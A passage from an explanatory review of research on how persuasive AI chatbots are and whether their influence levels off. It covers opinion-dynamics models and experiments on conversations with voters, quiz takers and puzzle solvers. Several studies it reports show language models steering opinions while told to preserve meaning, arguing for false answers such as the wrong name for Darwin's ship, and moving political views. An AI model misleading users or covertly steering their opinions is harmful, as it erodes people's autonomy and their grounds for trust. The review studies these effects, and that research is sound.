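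Whether saturation is partial or total therefore depends on whether the anchor stays fixed. Piccinin, Breschi and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation diffusion dynamics toward long-term behavioral shifts*, study this question for policies that promote services such as bike sharing. They point out that in earlier versions of the model a temporary incentive has no lasting effect, because opinions return to the level they would have had without it. In their own version, a policy's effects accumulate in the anchor, so the change lasts. They tested this version numerically, not on people.

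A slowly moving anchor would be easy to miss. Suppose that in each round the anchor moves 5% of the way towards a person's current opinion. In the example with a 60% anchor, opinion still jumps to about 46 within a few rounds and has reached only 47 by the tenth, which any observer would call a plateau. Yet it passes 60 after about 83 rounds and eventually approaches 80. (A later section reports a measurement of anchoring over four weeks of conversations.)

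A chatbot's influence also depends on whether its own opinion changes. Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* that a single media source that never adjusts its opinion has far more influence than one that adjusts like everyone else. They also studied two opposed sources in networks where everyone has the same number of connections. When the sources were equally strong, the average opinion did not move. When one was stronger and both renewed their slant each time opinions settled, almost everyone moved to an extreme after a limited number of rounds.

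Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model to AI systems that edit the posts people write to each other. In the model, such an editor is equivalent to an extra neighbour whose opinion never changes. They had nine language models improve or draft posts on 13 contested topics. Although the models were told to preserve the writer's meaning, their edits pushed opinions in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. They then simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let a model edit their posts. In the most favourable conditions, the final shift in average opinion on abortion was 8.9 times as large as the shift from editing alone. They also found cases in which the average levelled off while individual users' opinions kept changing.

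The slant of the edits and the network come from real data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues drew the strength of the anchor at random around values they chose, and the amplification depends heavily on that strength. Some human evidence supports the anchor itself. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. Those experiments provide no estimate of the weight people give to a chatbot, and the 10% in the tax example is an assumption.

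### When one belief opens the way to another

A person's openness may also rise after each change of mind. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) followed 7,416 Twitter users through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 7.6 million tweets to identify when each user first publicly endorsed any of 15 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that hospitals were secretly empty.

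Immediately after endorsing a first theory, users took up another at nearly 20 times the rate of users who had endorsed none. The rate returned to that baseline about 17 days after a first endorsement and about 38 days after a seventh. The effect of additional contacts who shared a theory soon levelled off for a first theory but kept growing for later ones, where having four or more such contacts nearly doubled the rate compared with having one. Users also preferred theories similar to those they had already endorsed, and took up theories from an unfamiliar group at about half the rate.

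Tschofenig and colleagues compared three explanations by simulation. If endorsing a theory changes nothing, some users still collect many theories, but the rate at which they endorse them does not jump after the first. If endorsing a theory makes people temporarily more open to all theories, the rate jumps, but related theories gain no more than unrelated ones. The whole pattern appeared only when each endorsement moved a person's outlook towards the theory just adopted. They chose the models' parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from the users.

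Part of the twentyfold difference must come from selection. In the previous section's mixed audience, 79% of the people persuaded by one conversation about tax are receptive to the chatbot's case, compared with 15% of the rest. If people are as receptive on housing as they are on tax, the persuaded group would be nearly four times as likely to change their minds about housing, even though being persuaded had not made anyone more receptive. Selection could also make the rate fall over the following weeks, since the most willing users move on to their next theory first. Tschofenig and colleagues acknowledge that selection may contribute, but argue that it does not explain why users favour related theories.

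Tschofenig and colleagues also built a larger simulation, using rates fitted to the observed users and the real network of replies and retweets. Preventing half of all first endorsements of a theory cut the simulated spread by about 73%, and locking users out for a week after each endorsement cut it by 69%. Prevention works well in the model because it also stops the increase in openness that follows an endorsement. However, they assumed that anyone stopped from endorsing a theory never endorses it later. The simulation also can't show the final level of belief, because nothing in it would end the spread. They stopped the runs that had no intervention once the number of endorsements matched the data, and ran the interventions for the average time this had taken.

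The study selected users through two conspiracy hashtags and recorded their public statements, so its rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbot users. If the same mechanism operates among chatbot users, the number of people persuaded of one belief could level off while the number persuaded of related beliefs is still rising. For example, the tax chatbot might run out of people to persuade about tax, while those it had already persuaded became more open to its views on public spending.

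### Simulated users

Using language models in place of people is much cheaper. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely a model was to accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston after being told how many of its ten peers had accepted it. The probability followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve, in which the first few peers had little effect, a few more made a large difference, and extra peers after that hardly mattered. For a plausible claim, the probability reached 50% with the support of about three expert peers or more than nine unreliable ones.

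A threshold of this kind can give a population two possible plateaus. Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 such agents in a network and found that, for moderately plausible claims, the same starting conditions sometimes led to near-total acceptance and sometimes to very little. They then added agents who never gave up the belief, a role that a persuading chatbot might play, and gradually removed them again. Establishing a consensus took considerable pressure, but the consensus then survived the removal of all the permanent believers. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a consensus and the pressure needed to maintain it was largest for the least plausible claim. If people behaved like this, a chatbot could stop operating without losing any of its reach, whereas in the forgetting model its reach starts to fall at once.

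There are good reasons to doubt that people behave as these agents did. The standard prompt described each agent as a reasonable person who tended to accept claims once enough trusted peers had done so, which largely built in the result. When the prompt described a sceptical character instead, the agents never accepted the claim, however many peers endorsed it. The experiment also left out the ordinary reasons why people abandon beliefs, such as forgetting, new evidence or a rival argument. The threshold was measured, but only on two small language models.

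In simulations of how beliefs spread, the choice of model can affect the results more than the social roles assigned to the agents. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents discussed medical statements. Giving the agents different roles, such as physician or mathematician, barely affected how far they came to agree, but replacing some agents with models trained for particular fields changed it a lot. A simulation intended to represent different kinds of people may therefore mostly reflect differences between models.

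Language models distort the opinions they pass on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama shifted them all downwards. Among agents without an anchor, one-sided distortions built up over many exchanges into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored agents running on the same models stayed much closer to the correct value. A consensus among simulated users can therefore be an artifact of how the models word opinions. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues more generally that such agents are poorly suited to the purpose of modelling, and contrasts them with Bass's equation, whose strength is that it describes the whole curve with two numbers.

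### An AI system that learns from its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that, unlike the chatbots in the examples so far, picks up its opinions from its users and then repeats them back. Users who mistake its answers for independent confirmation count their own beliefs twice and become more confident. The system learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. "Lock-in" is the paper's term for the result, a dominant belief that contrary evidence can no longer dislodge.

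In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. At every step each person makes a fresh, imperfect observation and combines it with the AI system's estimate, which in turn draws on everyone's current beliefs. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight λ1, and each person gives the AI system's a weight λ2. The outcome depends on the product

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

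which measures how much a belief gains in strength on one trip from the users to the AI system and back. When it is below 1, fresh observations win and everyone converges on the truth. When it is above 1, the echo outgrows the evidence and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues chose the weights rather than measuring them in people. Their condition looks easy to satisfy because the weights of many users add up. If the AI system instead divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person's opinion tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

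They also simulated the process with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read all their views. On each of four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, for example, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Simple averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the drift probably came from how the language model summarised or revised opinions. The researchers set the agents' trust in the authority through the prompt.

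Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those concerning morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety. If users and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, variety should decline over time, and the decline should steepen whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaced an old one.

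Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with usable data, although other measures gave a different result for one of them. Qiu and colleagues then compared each of the most active 1% of users with themselves, allowing for the passage of time. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but the result was statistically significant for only two of them, and not for the main one.

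These records come from real users, but they show which subjects people wrote about, not what they believed. Someone who starts asking only about abortion has narrowed their range of topics but may not have changed their mind. There was also no randomisation, so anything else that changed around the time of a new version could have affected the trend. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for only some users.

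## Experiments with a single conversation

The models above use an assumed chance that the chatbot persuades someone in one conversation. Researchers have since measured the effect of a first conversation on tens of thousands of people, and some have varied how much argument the conversation contained. Participants normally discuss an issue once and then leave, so these experiments cannot show how reach changes over time, but they do show how influence grows with the amount of argument.

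### How far one conversation moves people

For their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

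Other participants read a single 200-word message from the same kind of model instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than its message did, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). A message that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly 70% of the effect of a whole conversation with GPT-4o, and about two thirds with GPT-4.5. This suggests that a brief exposure produces most of the effect, although a message written to stand alone may be more persuasive than the opening turn of a dialogue. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their studies were smaller, and a gap of about three points is easy to miss in a small sample.

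The 9.4-point average is also well below the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy. Among people who had started out disagreeing, the effect of those combinations was 26.5 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point.

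In 2026 a partly overlapping team, Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They matched each participant live with either an AI or a person, without saying which, for a typed conversation about one of ten British policy proposals. The conversations had a median length of 6 turns and 14 minutes. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary survey participants, and others were the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament. A third group consisted of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters returned for a second experiment after spending eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

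| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI, and the best of them reached an estimated 9.9 points. The AI's results show that the debaters had not reached the limit of how far a quarter of an hour of argument can move people, even though coaching made no statistically significant difference to their persuasiveness.

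### How the effect grows with the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To measure the effect of this difference, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. People talked with both versions for the same number of turns, so the longer messages did not work by keeping people in the conversation.

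Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so

4.2 ÷ log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each extra claim adds about 0.3 points in a conversation with 12 claims and about 0.1 in one with 37. Another 10 points would take nearly four more doublings, or roughly 540 claims. At the AI's usual density, that is about 28,000 words. Few people would read that much in one sitting, which would limit the effect of a single conversation even if the curve had no ceiling.

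Two conditions can't establish the shape of a curve, though. Suppose that each claim has a 9% chance of being the one that convinces a given person, and that the effect would be 14.3 points if everyone eventually met theirs:

14.3 × (1 − 0.91ⁿ)

This curve gives 9.7 points for 12 claims and 13.9 for 37, so it fits the two versions of the AI as well as the logarithmic curve does. But on this curve the unrestricted AI has reached 97% of the maximum effect that more claims could produce, whereas on the logarithmic curve doubling its claims would add another 2.6 points.

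The remaining conditions support the logarithmic curve. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Returns therefore diminish as the number of claims rises, but nobody has yet demonstrated a ceiling. The researchers would not have detected one beyond the range they tested.

The figure of 2.6 points per doubling is less certain than the general shape of the curve. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Comparing the coached debaters with the unrestricted AI gives 4.1 points over about three doublings, or only 1.4 per doubling. The curve looks steeper in the 2025 study. Its most persuasive combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation against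 an average of 5.6, and their effect was 6.5 points larger, which is about 3.3 per doubling. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose those combinations for their persuasiveness and the combinations differed in more than the number of claims. The slowed AI also differed from the unrestricted one in other ways, since participants waited a minute and a half for each reply and rated the conversation as less enjoyable.

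Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, and these have different implications for saturation. Each claim might add a little to the case, in which case a second conversation with new claims would continue along the same flattening curve. A longer list might instead raise the odds that a person meets the one argument that works on them, and later conversations would then persuade only those who had not yet met theirs. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. They could form that impression in the first conversation, and later ones would then persuade them little further. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

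### Changes of mind from turn to turn

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied when in a conversation people's positions shift, which counting claims can't show. They assigned 266 American adults either to debate one of 50 everyday controversies with a chatbot that took the opposite side, or to read a static statement of the opposing view. One controversy was whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The debates lasted at least ten minutes. Afterwards, a second language model compared each of a participant's messages with the one before and labelled whether their position had shifted. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of a sample of its labels.

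The share of messages that showed a shift fell by about 1.6 percentage points each turn, and shifts were rare from around the twenty-first turn. At face value, this means that influence levels off within a single conversation, with most of the movement coming early.

Other explanations are possible. By the end, the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had moved an average of 1.2 points towards the participant's position on a five-point scale, so people may have stopped shifting in the later turns because the chatbot was disagreeing with them less. The participants who were still talking after twenty turns may also have been unusually fond of arguing or unusually firm in their views. The labels also counted shifts in both directions, so someone who softened in one message and hardened again in the next counted as moving twice.

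That last possibility matters because debating changed participants' own ratings little more than reading did. On the five-point scale, the average size of the change was 0.87 points after debating a standard chatbot, 0.93 after debating one that had the participant's personal details, and 0.75 after reading the static statement. The differences were not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people were flexible during the conversation but mostly returned to their original view. If so, the fall in shifts partly reflects people returning to their old opinions, and it can't be used to estimate a half-time for persuasion.

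### Larger models

Diminishing returns also appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using single written messages, found that each increase in size added less persuasion than the one before. The 2025 conversations gave a similar result, with persuasive effect rising 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, or about half a point per doubling. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve that could have levelled off, but it predicted the results no better than a straight line plotted against the logarithm of computation.

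A model's size mattered less than how developers trained it after pretraining. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. Among models whose later training was done by companies using their own methods, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in size was 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. In another test, the researchers had a small open model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the earlier version of GPT-4o.

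These results provide little evidence about whether a model runs out of people it can persuade, because every point on the curve comes from a different group of people, all new to the conversation. Each new model could be more persuasive than the last at first and still run out of receptive users after a few conversations.

Conversation can persuade people much more than a single written message does, so the diminishing returns from larger models writing such messages can't have arisen because people had no further to move. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people's persuadability has hard psychological limits. If larger models had stopped gaining because they had reached those limits, the flat curve would reflect the audience's limits as well as the models'.

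### Who changes their mind

In the expert-persuader experiments, 48% of the participants who initially opposed their assigned policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. The 48% includes people who would have changed their minds anyway, but on average the AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of the opponents than the human persuaders did.

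The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who already agreed had less room to move (a ceiling effect), so the larger lead among opponents does not necessarily mean that they are more receptive. If a conversation took everybody a fifth of the way from their starting point to 100, a person who started at 25 would move 15 points and a person who started at 75 would move 5, although the two are equally receptive. Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference, with the AI leading by 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.

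Otherwise the AI's advantage was fairly even across groups. The researchers divided participants in 14 ways, including by demographic and political characteristics, and the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. The lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is consistent with Coppock's finding that different groups respond to arguments in similar ways, though neither result shows how much individuals differ within a group. Because the lead compares AI with human persuaders, it would also understate the difference between groups if one were twice as receptive to both.

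### Well-known candidates and unfamiliar questions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during three national election campaigns. In each country, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, and measured preference on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other). They compared the two chatbots with each other instead of with a control group, so their main figure is the resulting difference in preference between the two groups.

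Among 2,306 participants in the United States, the gap between the audiences of the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots was 2.9 points. The gap between the audiences of opposing chatbots was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots, so a one-sided effect like those reported above would be about half as large. Each of the Canadian and Polish chatbots moved its audience by about 5 points from before the conversation to after it.

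Voters' minds were probably harder to change about the American candidates because voters knew them so well. One referee, in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, remarks that Donald Trump in particular inspires strong opinions that people often assume to be nearly fixed. By the autumn of 2024, most voters had been hearing the case for and against him for nine years. After that much exposure, one would expect a conversation with a chatbot to add little.

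The three experiments differed in other ways, however. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, and these persuaded people less than the ones about policy. But even in the policy conversations, the gap was only about 3.8 points.

A fourth experiment gives better evidence for the role of familiarity, since it took place in the same country and year. About 500 people in Massachusetts talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among those with no extreme view, people who heard the case for and people who heard the case against ended 22.7 points apart. Strong opponents ended 14.8 points more favourable than a control group. Strong supporters who heard the case against ended 5.6 points less favourable. In the first two groups, the effect on views about legalising drugs in general was about half as large or less. Views on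 cannabis, a much more familiar subject, were essentially unchanged. These groups were small, with 99 strong opponents, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Lin and colleagues also tested the role of evidence by telling the chatbots to avoid facts. The gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This supports the importance of factual claims, but it doesn't show at what point adding more of them would stop helping. In an exploratory analysis of which users were more receptive, Canadians who trusted AI more moved further, and older Poles moved less.

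Participants' stated likelihood of voting shows a clear ceiling effect. More than half of the Americans had put theirs at 100% before the conversation. Among Harris supporters who had not, those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended 5.2 points above those who talked with the pro-Trump one. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. Because most people on the chatbots' own side could not raise their rating, an average over everyone would misleadingly suggest that the chatbots could barely mobilise them.

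The researchers had told participants that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), note that people in a real campaign also see competing messages and can ignore the chatbot. They still consider the effects large for politics, where a realistic estimate of advertising's effect on vote choices is less than one percentage point.

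### Attitudes and actions

A campaign may care more about whether people sign, donate or vote than about what they believe. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI argued for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare or electoral reform. Participants who agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, and could give up at any point.

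Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, with smaller effects on donations. They also changed attitudes. In the second experiment, support for the petition moved by about 0.15 standard deviations. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

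Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Where participants said they had learned more, their attitudes had changed more, but signing had not increased. The claims curve may therefore apply only to beliefs. Facts can still help to raise money if they are about what a donation achieves. In the expert-persuader experiments, an AI using that approach raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

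These correlations compare versions of the AI, so the individuals whose minds changed may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight also had rather similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain.

The evidence about who responded is more useful for studying saturation. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a ceiling effect could explain this and concluded that it could not. Persuasion and mobilisation thus work mainly on different groups, and one can level off before the other. If the tax chatbot had won over every opponent it could, its count of new supporters would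 stop rising, but it might still get existing supporters to donate and sign petitions. Equally, signatures could stop within weeks while opponents were still slowly changing their minds, because a supporter can sign a particular petition only once.

### What a second conversation might add

Suppose the tax chatbot converts 48% of its opponents in their first conversation, as the AI did in the expert-persuader experiments, and that they all stay converted. If every remaining opponent has the same 48% chance in each later conversation, the total reaches 73% after two conversations and 86% after three. If the first conversation converted everyone who was open to the argument, the total stays at 48%. Both cases give the same result after one conversation, so a single-conversation experiment can't distinguish between them.

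The response of the 52% who remained opposed would settle the matter. Some may not have moved at all, while others may have moved from 10 to 45 on the scale, so that a second conversation with half the effect would carry them past the midpoint. Publishing the full spread of changes among these opponents and in a control group would narrow the possibilities without a new experiment, but it would not show whether people who had moved once could move again.

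Many participants took part more than once. In the three expert-persuader experiments on policy, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each, usually on different issues. The AI was already more persuasive than the human persuaders in participants' first session, so its lead did not depend on practice or familiarity. But that lead could stay constant even if people grew more resistant to both. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine, so they had little chance to become wary of AI in particular.

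The timing of the measurement is another difficulty because participants gave their ratings minutes after the last argument, and most of the effect later faded. A researcher who saw a 13-point rise in each of several monthly conversations might mistake it for steady accumulation, even though the person returned to the same starting point between conversations.

The results also exclude people who would decline to discuss politics with a chatbot, even for pay, and who may be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's influence outside such studies may depend on how often people talk with it, and they name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

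## Experiments with repeated conversations

In several experiments, the same people talked with an AI repeatedly over periods ranging from half an hour to a month. Most of these experiments changed the subject between conversations, so they show whether people come to trust or distrust a persuader, not whether it eventually persuades everyone it can on one issue.

### A lead that shrank over ten questions

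Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. A fifth of them took it alone. Each of the others discussed all ten questions with the same persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, for two to three minutes per question. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When Claude had to argue for the wrong answer to a question about the name of Charles Darwin's ship, the Beagle, it told one participant that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour.

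The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful advice. The researchers revealed the right answers only at the end of the study.

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. These compliance rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. Compliance with human persuaders stayed level. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the same human persuaders, but its lead shrank by 0.8 points per question and was roughly gone by the end.

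Most of the decline came from questions on which the AI was arguing for a wrong answer.

| Persuader | Change per question when arguing for a wrong answer (points) | Change per question when arguing for the right answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 | −0.43 |
| Human persuaders | −0.03 | +0.24 |

Only the two figures for AI systems arguing for wrong answers differ significantly from zero. If the decline was linear, compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell from about 53% on the first question to about 39% on the tenth. People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Claude's misleading effect therefore fell from roughly 23 percentage points to roughly 9 in half an hour.

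### Why the audience had not run out

A success rate can fall without any user becoming harder to persuade. In the earlier model of receptive and reluctant users, the tax chatbot's rate falls because it persuades the receptive users first, leaving mostly reluctant ones. That can't have happened in the quiz, because the same people answered all ten questions, and each question was new, so Claude had not yet changed anybody's mind about it. Someone it had persuaded about Darwin's ship could still be persuaded about the Incas.

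Tiredness is not a good explanation either, because people with human persuaders went through the same ten questions and kept complying at the same rate. The most likely cause is learned resistance, meaning that people became less willing to take the AI's word.

People seem to have become better at noticing when Claude was wrong, or readier to act on their doubts, rather than distrustful of all its advice. Claude's true advice raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, so if people had stopped listening, their compliance with right answers could have fallen by about 12 points. It fell by about 4, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

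Liu and colleagues also looked for what triggered the resistance. They treated quiz takers as having noticed that the AI was wrong if it argued for a wrong answer and they were still at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before this happened to 60.5% afterward, and compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

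The researchers had not planned this analysis, and its obvious weakness is that people who catch a persuader giving bad advice tend to know more, so they would follow such advice less often anyway. But the same selection applies to people with human partners, who showed no drop, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

About half of the quiz takers with a human partner thought they were talking with an AI, yet their compliance with wrong answers did not decline significantly either. This group was small (161 people), but the result suggests that people hold errors against an AI more because of how it communicates than because they believe it is a machine and may expect it to be consistent. The researchers had a newer Claude model count the kinds of repetitive phrasing and argument in each persuader's messages to a quiz taker. It found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for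 human persuaders. Someone who has heard the same confident formula six times may start to recognise it as a tactic.

Claude argued for a falsehood on about half of the questions. Few commercial chatbots would mislead their users so often, so resistance probably built up faster in the quiz than it would in ordinary use. A straight line fitted to ten questions also can't show where the decline would stop.

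### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

Quiz takers could tell when Claude was wrong only if they already knew the answer. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people are told the answer. Their participants discussed five puzzles with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the adviser still had, and had it always disagree with the participant, so that persuading them meant getting them to switch answers.

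In some versions of the experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. In others they saw none until the end.

| Participants saw the right answers? | Confidence before the fifth conversation | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (Experiment 1) | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No (Experiment 2) | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
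| Yes (Experiment 3) | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| No (Experiment 3) | High | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). The first two experiments had about 125 students each and took place at different times, so differences between the two groups of students could have explained the contrast in results. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not.

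Among participants who had just seen the adviser fail four times, 61% of those unsure of their own answer still followed it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since people who are nearly guessing often change their answers. When participants were confident and correct, the discredited adviser persuaded 21%, against a chance rate of about 3%, but even that gap was not statistically significant because there were so few participants.

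Participants without feedback often spotted a bad argument and rejected it. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet after rejecting a bad argument, participants trusted the adviser just as much on the next puzzle. They were apparently sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

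Rapport doesn't seem to explain the effect of a good record. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming an answer. These hints persuaded far fewer people, but when participants received feedback, a bad record still cut the hints' success rate from 25% to 6%. People may have treated the adviser much as they would a thermometer, relying on it less after seeing it give wrong readings.

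### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found little sign that an AI system becomes more persuasive as people get to know it. If it did, experiments with a single conversation would underestimate its influence. In their fourth experiment, which gave all participants feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four conversations in which GPT-5 had been right every time, the figure was 90%, which was not significantly higher. They conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than build it.

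That conclusion may be slightly too strong. GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in most of the first conversations behind the 83%, which made its task easier than in the last one. In the first conversations where chance decided whether it argued for the truth, its success rate was 74%. From there, the rate rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a record that was half wrong. The rise was only marginally significant when the researchers used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether GPT-5 was arguing for the truth. Human advisers' success rate rose only from 50% to 51% after a perfect record.

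The quiz and puzzle results are easier to reconcile than they seem, even though quiz takers grew more resistant without anyone telling them the answers. At the rate seen in the quiz, four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong would lower the adviser's success by only about 6 points. With 35 to 50 people in each group, Experiment 2 could easily have missed a change that small. The quiz was also easier. People taking it alone got 70% right, so many could check Claude against what they knew, whereas students got only about half of the puzzles right.

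If resistance depends on how often people discover errors, it should develop slowly on political questions, because nobody tells users whether a chatbot was right about, for example, the effects of a tax cut. Jones and colleagues make the same point about historical, interpersonal and political matters, which may never be clearly settled. However, the puzzles in their study all had correct answers, and they doubt that the findings extend to views that are part of people's identity. A later section discusses whether outside warnings could substitute for feedback about errors.

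### When the persuader gives way

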